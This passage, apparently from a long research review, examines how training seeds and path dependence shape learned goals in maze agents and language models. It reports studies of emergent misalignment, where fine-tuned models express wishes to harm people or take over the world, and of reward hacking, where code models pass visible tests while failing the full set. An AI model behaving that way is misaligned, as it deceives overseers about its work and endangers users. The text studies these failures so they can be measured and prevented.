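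Test noise probably explains little of the rest, because a share measured over 1,000 mazes has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Some agents had clearly learned something else. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it had learned to pursue the line shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

A further experiment is harder to reconcile with the channel explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible in only one channel, so the agents had no choice of channel. The researchers expected no misgeneralization, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half went to each, and the researchers could not explain why. The problem may be the same as in the two-weight model. The target never contained green during training, so training may have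 done little to determine how the network responds to green in a target. That response would then depend largely on the network's initial weights, and a yellow line might attract some agents and repel others.

### One agent in 512

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched the results for outliers.

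Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only one of the 512 agents that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A yellow line is invisible in the blue channel, so heavy reliance on blue could produce this preference. But two other agents very strongly preferred blue lines and did not stand out in the same way, so reliance on blue is probably not the whole explanation.

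The researchers listed ten of the 512 agents as unusual, although they attributed one agent's odd results to chance. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue channel, and another did worse than random movement when each line was visible in only one channel. Each oddity was very rare, but almost 2 percent of the agents were odd in some way.

The researchers found these agents by sorting and clustering the results, without first specifying what they were looking for. Among hundreds of agents with 22 measurements each, some agent will always be the most extreme. Agent-439's preference is too strong to be test noise, but the researchers picked out this behaviour because it was rare. Testing for it specifically in a new sweep would give a fairer estimate of its frequency than "one in 512".

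These experiments also cannot show which source of chance matters, because the seed determined both the initial weights and the mazes each agent trained on. A crossed design could separate the two by pairing every initialization with every set of mazes. With ten of each and two runs per pair, it would take 200 runs, or about 130 GPU-hours.

### A different goal or a different view of the maze

An agent that uses only the green channel may have the same goal as other agents even though it walks to the yellow gem. The red line is invisible to it, and the gem is the nearest thing to its target that it can see. Similarly, a colour-blind person looking for a red cup may come back with a green one because they can't tell the two colours apart.

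If an agent cannot detect a red line, it cannot pursue one, so going to the gem instead may not count as goal misgeneralization. Episode length does not reveal this problem, because an agent that walks straight to the gem also finishes quickly. Placing the red line alone in the maze and counting the agent's steps to it would be a better check of capability.

If Ramanauskas and Şimşek are right, the agents that chose the green line over the gem in the green-line test were mainly those that used the green channel. Many of these agents would have chosen the gem over a red line, but they went to the line once it was visible to them. This is some indirect evidence that they were looking for lines all along.

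However, the distinction between goals and perception is less clear for a neural network than for a person. These agents have no separate part that identifies objects before another part chooses among them. "Seeks lines but cannot see red" and "seeks lines that contain green" predict the same choices in these tests. CoinRun has the same ambiguity, since an agent whose reward estimates ignore the coin could be described as blind to coins. But that agent also competently pursues something else, and its path through the permeable wall shows what that is.

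*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a case in which two models could understand computer code equally well but learn to predict different things. A developer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The model may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or what a human engineer would say about it. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

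The colour-channel study is therefore strong evidence that the seed can change which object a competent agent pursues, but weaker evidence that the seed changes an agent's goal independently of what the agent can detect. The even split among agents trained on red lines may be a better example of the latter, since both the yellow line and the red gem were visible in the channel those agents had learned to use, though nobody has established what caused the split.

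### Testing whether preferences form a goal

An agent's choice between two objects is weak evidence that it has a goal. If it has one, its choices should also be consistent across many pairs. Brown and Young (2026) tested this with 298 maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them a second time with a different target. Finally, they tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

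Their model gives each object a score $s$ and predicts that the agent will choose A over B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

No set of scores would fit inconsistent preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The researchers estimated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so this result is good evidence of stable preferences. But it does not show whether those preferences come from the agent's goals or its perception, because an object the agent cannot see would also get a low score.

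Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did. The earlier agents' tendency to choose the yellow gem therefore does not show that agents that learn from images generally prefer colour to shape.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. They explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and training raises the values of the target's features until their sum is high enough. In a simplified version, all values start at 0 and training stops when the values of the target's features add up to 2. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the second target is a black cross, the values of black and cross already add up to 1, so training adds 0.5 to each. The final values are 1 for red, 1.5 for cross and 0.5 for black, so the agent still values red more than black, although its latest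 target was a black cross. If the black cross had come first, the agent would value black more than red.

As in the two-weight model, training leaves unchanged whatever the current task does not involve. So if the seed affects what an agent learns in the first stage, that effect could survive later training on a different target. But stage order had a fairly small effect overall, and a version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

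Brown and Young trained each pipeline with only one seed, so they could not measure between-run variance directly. Their predictions give a rough idea of how large it might be. Using 57 numbers shared by all the agents, their model predicted the choices of agents from pipelines it had not been fitted to. Its improvement over uniform guessing was about 78 percent of the improvement from fitting separate scores to every agent. The remaining 22 percent would include unpredictable effects of the seed, along with the model's own errors. But many of the two-stage agents began as copies of the same 12 first-stage agents, and any accidents of training they shared could make the pipelines look more predictable than they are.

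### Broader training and the spread between runs

The obvious remedy for a proxy goal is to include training levels in which the proxy fails. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. This only works if the developer knows which levels to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied minimax-regret training, which searches for such levels automatically.

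An agent's regret in a maze $\theta$ is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward its policy $\pi$ earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has low average regret if the cheese is rarely elsewhere, so ordinary training may not remove this behavior. But with rewards between 0 and 1, its regret in a maze where it misses the cheese can be close to 1. Minimax-regret training aims to minimize the worst-case regret, so it concentrates on these mazes. Searching for mazes with low reward would work less well, because the search would fill up with mazes that no agent can solve, which have low reward but no regret.

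An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and therefore also on average over any mixture of mazes. Any two runs that meet this standard can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in average reward on any mixture, whereas ordinary training guarantees neither bound.

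In practice, a program keeps a collection of mazes with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version also adds edited copies of these mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary training in three tasks. When the proxy was the corner, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour until about 10 percent of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent. When the program could calculate regret exactly, the editing version worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. With estimated regret, the editing version did worse than ordinary training in the most complex task, where the agent had to collect keys to open chests.

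How a target appears in the agent's input mattered here too. In one task, the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The researchers encoded the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in one. When they reduced the dish to one channel, even ordinary training became fairly robust. The six-channel setup resembles the version of the two-weight model in which the wrong feature has larger values. In both, training favours the cue with the stronger signal.

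It is harder to tell from the results whether these methods make runs more alike. The researchers published averages and standard errors across seeds, which do not show whether every run improved or a few still failed completely. The averages do limit how much runs can differ. If runs pursue the proxy in a share $\bar\theta$ of mazes on average, the between-run variance of that share is at most $\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)$. The standard deviation could therefore be as high as 50 percentage points when the average is 50 percent, but no more than 14 when the average is 2 percent. Broader training that nearly eliminates the average failure must also keep the spread small. But adding only a few informative mazes could increase the spread if some runs learn the intended goal and others keep the proxy. Even an average of 2 percent could mean that one run in fifty always pursues the proxy.

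The researchers also moved the cheese around a single maze to map where individual agents failed. Some agents trained with regret-based methods still had blind spots, cheese positions they did not reliably reach. These maps cover only the first of eight seeds for each method. Mapping the other seven would show whether the blind spots vary with the seed or stay in the same places, as we would expect from a shared bias.

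## Misaligned behaviour in language models fine-tuned with different seeds

Researchers have to infer a language model's aims from what it writes. The closest parallel to an agent learning the wrong goal is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in general. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then included statements that it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world, although nothing in the fine-tuning data expressed such wishes.

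When a model is fine-tuned on insecure code, the rules "write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit every example, so a different seed could in principle lead the model to learn a different rule. So far, seeds seem to have little effect on whether strongly harmful training data make a model misaligned. They have more effect on when the misalignment appears and whether a remedy works.

### How researchers score it

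In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) built a test of 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, power and self-preservation. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code finished it with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned.

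Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even if the examples are harmless. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of each model on secure code and measured the difference between the two average scores:

$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{s}_{\text{insecure}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the insecure code did more damage than the secure code. A model counted as emergently misaligned if this difference was statistically significant.

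The choice of questions can greatly change the result. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, Schreiber and Goldstein found a gap of 11.7 percentage points between the secure and insecure versions of GPT-4o. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the gap was 6.5 points. The choice of judge matters too. When a second language model scored 100 of the completions, its scores matched the first model's only moderately well.

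In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight types of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. Models fine-tuned with different seeds could also differ in this way, even if their average scores are the same.

### Twelve models and two seeds

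Schreiber and Goldstein tested twelve open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 coding examples with two seeds, although the second result is missing for one model. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so both runs of a model shared the same pretrained weights.

The table gives $\Delta$ for six of the models. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if secure and insecure code had the same effect.

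| | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (under 0.001) | +4.42 (under 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (under 0.001) | +1.21 (under 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (0.051) | +2.06 (under 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (0.205) | +2.29 (0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (0.192) | +1.00 (under 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) |

The first two models were significantly misaligned with both seeds, and the next three with only one. The researchers counted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five other models as showing no emergent misalignment.

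It is tempting to conclude that the seed determined whether the middle three models became misaligned. But a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. For Llama-3.1-70B, a p-value of 0.051 means that 0.99 is about 1.95 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.51. If the second result is equally precise, the gap between the seeds, in standard errors, is

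$$\frac{2.06-0.99}{\sqrt{0.51^2+0.51^2}} \approx 1.5.$$

Test noise alone would produce a gap this large about 14 percent of the time. More generally, if a model's true effect is just strong enough to reach significance half the time, exactly one of two seeds will show a significant effect half the time, even if the seed makes no difference.

The two values for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct are small but precise, and they have opposite signs. By the same calculation, the gap between them is about 2.8 standard errors, which noise would produce only about 0.5 percent of the time. This is the study's best evidence that two seeds differ, even though the researchers classified the model as unaffected. But with eleven models to compare, there is about a 5 percent chance that noise would make at least one pair look this different. For the eight other models whose published p-values allow the calculation,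 the gaps between seeds are about as large as we would expect from noise.

These calculations are rough because they treat a model's 720 completions as independent, though they come from only 240 prompts. Because $\Delta$ compares two trained models, an unusual secure-code run could also change it as much as an unusual insecure-code run.

The second seed gave the higher value in all five models that were misaligned on at least one seed. If each seed shuffled the examples into the same order for every model, the second seed's order may have been slightly more harmful. But there is about a one in 16 chance that the same seed would give the higher value in all five models by luck alone.

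### When misalignment begins

The researchers also saved each model several times during its roughly 40 training steps. For each run that became misaligned, they found the last saved version that was not significantly worse than the secure-code version. In DeepSeek-V3.1, this version came from step 8 on both seeds. In Qwen3-235B, it came from step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other, although the two runs ended with similar scores.

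This difference matters for early stopping, the remedy Schreiber and Goldstein recommend. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so a developer who wants the narrow skill can often stop in between. But a developer who found step 24 safe in the first Qwen3-235B run and reused it in the second would stop too late. Stopping the second run at step 12 would avoid significant misalignment, but the model would have learned only 75 percent of the task, compared with 97 percent in the first run.

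Results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, varied more. On one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had fully learned the task by step 20 and was still as truthful as its secure-code version. On the other, the last version before truthfulness fell was at step 3, when the model had learned only 6 percent of the task, so stopping early enough to preserve truthfulness meant giving up nearly all of the task. Early stopping also worked for Llama-3.1-70B on one seed but not the other. The seed on which it failed was the one that had narrowly missed significance on the sentence-completion test, so a developer who relied on that test alone might have thought it the safer run.

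Some of this variation is noise, because the last safe step depends on whether each saved version crosses the threshold for significance, and a borderline result could move that step by several steps. Plotting $\Delta$ with its margin of error for every saved version would be more informative. Either way, a developer should test each run separately instead of reusing a stopping step from another run.

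### Where the runs agree

Insecure code is a fairly weak cause of emergent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice instead, all twelve became significantly misaligned. Medical advice is closer in subject to the test questions, many of which concern harm, so this result partly measures behaviour that the training taught directly. But it fits a general pattern in which runs behave similarly when the training data have a strong effect and differ when the effect is borderline.

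OpenAI researchers also found consistent results with strongly harmful data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on good or bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and on secure or insecure code, with three seeds for each dataset. They tested the models on 44 prompts, using a strict definition of misalignment that required malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Training on bad advice in each of the eight fields led to a similar amount of misalignment, and training on good advice led to none.

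They also found a recurring pattern of internal activity, or feature, that they associate with a "toxic persona" in every emergently misaligned model they examined. An informal check used three fine-tuning seeds each for a Llama model and a Qwen model. In both, about three quarters of the 200 features that changed most were the same on every seed, so different seeds seem to lead to similar internal changes. The resulting models may still differ in how misaligned they are, since the same feature can be more active in one model than another.

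If several solutions fit the harmful data, some way of training might lead to a less harmful one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a method by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each training step is. In some runs the step size fell smoothly, and in others it rose and fell repeatedly. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss, meaning it had learned the bad advice better, but was also better aligned on other questions.

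The largest such gap in alignment was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the 24 questions often used to test emergent misalignment. It was much smaller on larger tests. On questions about harm, for example, the largest gap in harmlessness scores fell from 15.7 points with 24 questions to 9.6 with 50, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with all 320. On tests of 200 questions or more, the researchers put the largest gap at only 2 to 5 points. They concluded that no schedule had found a meaningfully better solution.

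Randomness in the answers does not alone explain the large gaps on small tests. Each run answered each of the 24 questions 100 times. A score between 0 and 100 has a standard deviation of at most 50, so the average of 2,400 answers has a standard error of at most about 1 point. The runs must therefore have differed on those particular questions, but these differences mostly averaged out over a broader set.

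Zhang and colleagues varied schedules rather than seeds, and tested only one model and one dataset. A new schedule changes the course of training, so the result is some evidence that other small changes would also lead to similar average misalignment. They also found that misalignment generally increased as training loss fell, so some apparent differences between seeds may reflect how far each run had progressed.

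The direction of change was also the same across seeds in a study of fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two general question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case.

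The size of the increase was less consistent. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion weights complied with 73 percent of the requests when fine-tuned with one seed and 82 percent with another. If five models were equally compliant, randomness in their answers would typically spread their scores over less than 5 percentage points, so the seeds probably account for some of this gap, although the researchers selected it as the largest. A gap this large could reverse a comparison between two safety methods if each method were run only once.

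### Remedies that hold in some runs

Reinforcement learning has produced larger differences between seeds, especially in tests of remedies. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine harmful behaviour to a special mode, marked by a made-up token. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained a model with 120 billion weights on invented documents about AI systems that behave badly only in that mode. They then rewarded the model for giving dangerous advice while the token was present, and tested whether it still behaved well without the token.

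The study compared seven sets of midtraining documents. Four described harmful behaviour, and three covered other subjects for comparison, such as an AI system that relates every question to baking. The study also tested inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining. In this method, the model is told during reinforcement learning that it is a harmful assistant, so that it associates the bad behaviour with that instruction.

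Only one of the eight treatments, which used documents that combined three kinds of harmful behaviour, kept misalignment without the token close to zero on every seed. Each of the other seven, including inoculation prompting, had at least one run in which the misalignment spread. A developer who used one of these seven to train a single model, on one seed, could have wrongly concluded that it worked.

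The successful treatment may not be reliable either. A treatment that fails a third of the time has a 30 percent chance of showing no failures in three runs. The average scores are also hard to interpret, because misalignment began hundreds of steps apart in different runs and sometimes had not begun when training stopped. The average curve therefore rises gradually even if each run changes fairly abruptly. The models' ability to follow formatting instructions, by contrast, improved steadily in every run.

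Seeds also changed how models interpreted the token. After reinforcement learning, the researchers told three models that they were *not* in the special mode, and none responded fully correctly to the negation. One gave dangerous advice and was misaligned on broader questions, another gave dangerous advice but was less misaligned on broader questions, and the third was less misaligned on both.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports a larger sample in its study of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. It covers ten seeds trained with a penalty meant to discourage hacking and ten trained without it. The models wrote programs, and a model counted as hacking if its programs passed the tests it could see but failed the full set.

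| Result after training | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Honest | 1 | 7 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the seven hacking runs passed the visible tests on at least 90 percent of problems but passed all the tests on under 2 percent. The one honest run had learned almost nothing and did not pass all the tests on any problem. With the penalty, the seven honest runs passed all the tests on 23 to 45 percent of problems. The penalty clearly helped, since getting seven useful honest models with it and none without it would be very unlikely by chance.

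The penalty failed to prevent hacking in two of ten runs. One of the two passed the visible tests on 92 percent of problems and all the tests on 7 percent, much like the runs without the penalty. The other was closer to the boundary between hacking and honest runs, at 68 and 35 percent, while one of the runs labelled honest had 52 and 27 percent. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. More data of this kind should follow, as *SimHack* (2026) has recorded ten seeds for each of two models on programming tasks with a similar loophole.

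### Why reinforcement-learning runs come apart

Chance may explain the spread in starting times. In the reinforcement learning that O'Brien and colleagues used, the model gives eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that receive higher rewards than the others more likely. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that almost always refuses to give dangerous advice must therefore produce a dangerous answer by chance before training can make such answers more likely.

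Each training step used eight prompts and therefore 64 answers. Suppose a model initially gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and all its other answers earn the same reward. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in a step is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{64} \approx 0.0064,$$

so the first will take about 157 steps on average. But 5 percent of runs will get one within 8 steps, and another 5 percent will wait more than about 470. Identical models could thus begin to change hundreds of steps apart through luck alone. Real training is less simple, since partly dangerous answers also earn some reward and one success may not be enough, but the calculation gives delays of roughly the right size.

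If chance affects only when a model learns a behaviour, all the runs may eventually learn it, and testing them at a fixed step will exaggerate their differences. A low misalignment score could mean that the remedy worked or that the model had not yet learned the harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to check how misaligned each model is with the token present. The remedy is working if the model gives dangerous advice only with the token. If the model gives none with or without it, the run can't yet show whether the remedy works.

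Timing does not easily explain every difference, however. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. They wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning influenced its decision, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. They compared a reward for correct decisions with one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning, using three seeds for each.

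To measure this dependence, they cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with irrelevant text of the same length, and counted how often the decision changed. If the content of the reasoning matters, the irrelevant text should change more decisions than cutting the reasoning off does. The table shows the difference as a share of all decisions.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
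| Reward for correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Added bonus for using the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Each of the six results is statistically significant if we count every test question as a separate observation. Yet under the first reward, one seed gives a significantly negative result and the other two give significantly positive ones. A study with one run per reward could have produced any of nine comparisons, of which six would have made the bonus look helpful, two would have made it look harmful, and one would have been a tie.

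Averaged over seeds, the bonus is ahead by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.055. Mendi and Bent conclude that rewards should be compared across training runs, not test questions. Three runs of each are too few to detect an effect of this size, so the results don't rule out an effect of the bonus.

### What the seed itself explains

None of these studies separates the possible sources of randomness, such as the initial values of the added weights and the order of the examples, so they can show that reruns differ but not which source caused the difference.

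The content of the training data seems to have a larger effect than the seed on whether models become less safe. To test this, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in their datasets but replaced the human answers with ones written by the Llama model itself. In tests with five seeds, fine-tuning the model on its own answers reduced safety far less than fine-tuning it on the human ones.

*An Emergent Mirage (2026)* found that emergent misalignment was very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. A few aligned examples appeared to reverse it almost at once, but after the researchers removed a superficial difference between the datasets, the models became susceptible to misalignment again. Comparisons of seeds therefore need exactly the same examples in every run, or researchers may mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the seed.

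The published spreads could also be too small, because most of these runs shared a pretrained model. Repeating only post-training hid most of the variation in which requests a model refused, and the same may be true of misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues provide a hint that earlier stages matter. They repeated midtraining with the same recipe and the same amount of text, but with a fresh sample of documents. The original model's protection had held under reinforcement learning on every seed, but the new model's was much weaker. All the successful runs had started from a single midtrained model, so they tested the midtraining recipe only once. The researchers concluded that whether midtraining produces lasting protection is partly a matter of chance.

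## Whether larger models and longer training make runs agree

The studies that repeated pretraining to measure refusals or out-of-distribution behaviour used models with at most about a billion weights. Deployed models can be hundreds of times larger and train on far more text. If separate runs become more alike as models grow, large models vary less from run to run than these results suggest. There is some evidence that runs do become more alike in how they predict ordinary text, but much less that they do in what they refuse or which goals they learn.

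### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which a model's final behaviour depends on the details and course of its training. Alignment researchers use the term for several properties that may not always occur together. These include how much separate runs differ, how much a small change to the training recipe alters the result, and how well a test partway through training predicts the finished model's behaviour.

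The two-weight model can have high or low path dependence. When the second, misleading feature has the values +2 and −2, ordinary training from small weights ends near (0.2, 0.4) and gets the new case wrong, with an output of −0.6. If the second feature is instead zero in every example during an early phase of training, the model can reduce its loss only through the first feature, so the first weight rises to 1. When the second feature returns, the loss is already near zero, so the weights stay near (1, 0). The output on the new case is then about +1, which is correct.

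Here the first feature blocks the second, because learning it removes the error that would have driven further learning. Path dependence can also be high when a network has several separate stable solutions. Once a run has settled into one, small changes to its weights no longer move it to another.

Adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes the same model much less path dependent. Both (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.4) fit the data, but the second pair is smaller overall, so weight decay slowly moves the model towards it. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $\eta_k$ is the size of step $k$ after the early phase, the output on the new case is approximately

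$$-0.6 + 1.6\,e^{-\lambda\sum_k \eta_k}.$$

The output changes from positive to negative when $\lambda\sum_k\eta_k$ reaches about 1. The training loss stays close to zero throughout, so you can't tell from the training results that the model has switched to the wrong rule. Something similar could happen in a large network if a more efficient mechanism forms late in training and replaces an earlier one. Path dependence is also low if one solution is so strongly favoured that nearly every run finds it.

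If path dependence is high, two developers using almost the same recipe could end up with models that have different goals. One developer's safety tests would then be weak evidence about the other's model. But tests during training would be more useful, because a goal the model had already learned would probably last, and so would an early correction.

With low path dependence, similar recipes would produce similar models, so a fault in one developer's model would probably also appear in other developers' models. Tests during training would be less reliable, because a late transition could replace what they had found. In the example with weight decay, a test soon after the early phase would find the right rule, but the finished model would have the wrong one.

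### Training as random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give perhaps the strongest argument for low path dependence. Imagine choosing a network's weights at random many times and keeping only the networks that fit all the training data. Some functions arise from far more settings of the weights than others, so they will turn up more often. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights produce the function $f$. For any $f$ that fits the training set $S$, the probability among the networks we keep is

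$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is the Bayesian posterior, with $P(f)$ as the prior. The procedure involves no gradual learning, so the result cannot depend on the order in which a network learns things.

To test whether real training gives similar probabilities, the researchers typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. They stopped training each network once it classified every training example correctly, then counted how often each function appeared. They treated two networks as having the same function if both gave the same labels to all the test examples. They estimated $P_B$ separately, using an approximation for very wide networks.

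The two probabilities agreed closely across several network designs and optimizers on two-class tasks, including image recognition and film-review classification. $P_B$ varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions and was much higher for simple ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already proposed this bias as the reason networks do well on new examples. Because $P_B$ varied so much, a few functions could account for nearly all runs, regardless of the path each run took.

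Mingard and colleagues describe the match as a first-order result and found that the choice of optimizer and batch size had smaller but measurable effects. Their test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the experiments do not show which rules the networks would follow out of distribution.

Even if training matches Bayesian sampling exactly, runs can still disagree, as the original two-weight model shows. Suppose its starting weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. Bayesian sampling draws pairs of weights from this curve and keeps only those that add up to 1, which does not change the distribution of the difference $w_1 - w_2$. Gradient descent also brings the sum to 1 without changing the difference, so it produces the same distribution of weights. Yet half the runs get the new case wrong, depending entirely on their initial weights.

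The Bayesian argument predicts how often each rule will appear, so runs will agree only if one rule is far more probable than the rest. If each extra bit needed to describe a rule halved its probability, a rule that needed ten more bits than another would appear about a thousandth as often. Two goals of similar complexity, such as reaching a coin and reaching a wall, could both be common.

### What repeated pretraining shows

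Van der Wal and colleagues studied fifty pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Performance and several internal measures followed much the same course in all but two runs. Both exceptions were among the ten largest models, and in both the training loss suddenly spiked and performance dropped.

The researchers looked for warning signs in the weights. They calculated statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights in each saved version, then used these statistics to assign each version to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers fell back to earlier ones. The outliers began to deviate well before their scores dropped. But reliably predicting final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the prediction would not have saved a developer much compute.

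Longer training did not make these models agree more on individual answers. Agreement on multiple-choice questions peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak may have occurred only because the models began with the same wrong default answers.

Fehlauer and colleagues compared the probabilities that these models gave to every possible next token, using five of the ten seeds. For a text $s$ and two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ trained with different seeds, they defined convergence as

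$$\mathrm{conv}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Convergence, averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, went through four phases.

| Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models are doing |
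|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Barely changes | Giving every token a similar probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Starting to use context, in different ways |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly | Learning to use patterns earlier in the text |

The models' average loss fell throughout training, so during the third phase they became less alike even as they got better at prediction. In the last phase, runs of larger models converged faster, while those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The five seeds included one of van der Wal and colleagues' two outliers, so agreement among normal runs of the largest model may be somewhat higher than the published average.

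These results are compatible with the flat agreement on multiple-choice answers. When two options are nearly tied, a small difference in probability can change a model's choice, so models can give increasingly similar probabilities and still choose different answers.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, repeated pretraining at a larger scale, training ten models with seven billion weights on 210 billion tokens each and changing only the initialization. The table compares the standard deviation between runs with the standard error of a single run's score, which reflects the limited number of questions. All figures are in percentage points.

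| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions of events) | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On the first three benchmarks, the runs' scores differed by less than the uncertainty in one run's score. On the last two they differed by more, even though every run answered the same questions, so it is likely that many answers changed together from run to run. The models scored close to chance on MMLU, where guessing scores 25, so the differences there may reflect a tendency such as favouring one answer letter.

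Madaan and colleagues also found that the spread between runs stayed fairly constant as scores improved, so longer training did not noticeably reduce it. But the runs ended at 210 billion tokens, which may have been too early to reveal some differences. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture improved suddenly on MMLU after about 800 billion tokens. If separate runs make such a jump at different times, their scores could temporarily differ more than they did in this study.

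Few such experiments exist because they cost so much. Madaan and colleagues' ten runs took roughly 153,000 GPU-hours in total. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models that van der Wal and colleagues later retrained, estimated the cost of 25 seeds at about $10 million. Madaan and colleagues' ten larger models could be very useful for stress tests, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the models were not public.

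Other evidence on size is mixed. In *Physics of Language Models*, HellaSwag scores and average prediction quality were fairly stable across eight seeds, but accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly. Refusals varied between pretraining runs only slightly less at one billion weights than at 150 million. In the experiments on English questions, the larger networks fell into two clusters and the smaller ones into one, although clusters can also merge as models grow.

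### Average predictions and rare situations

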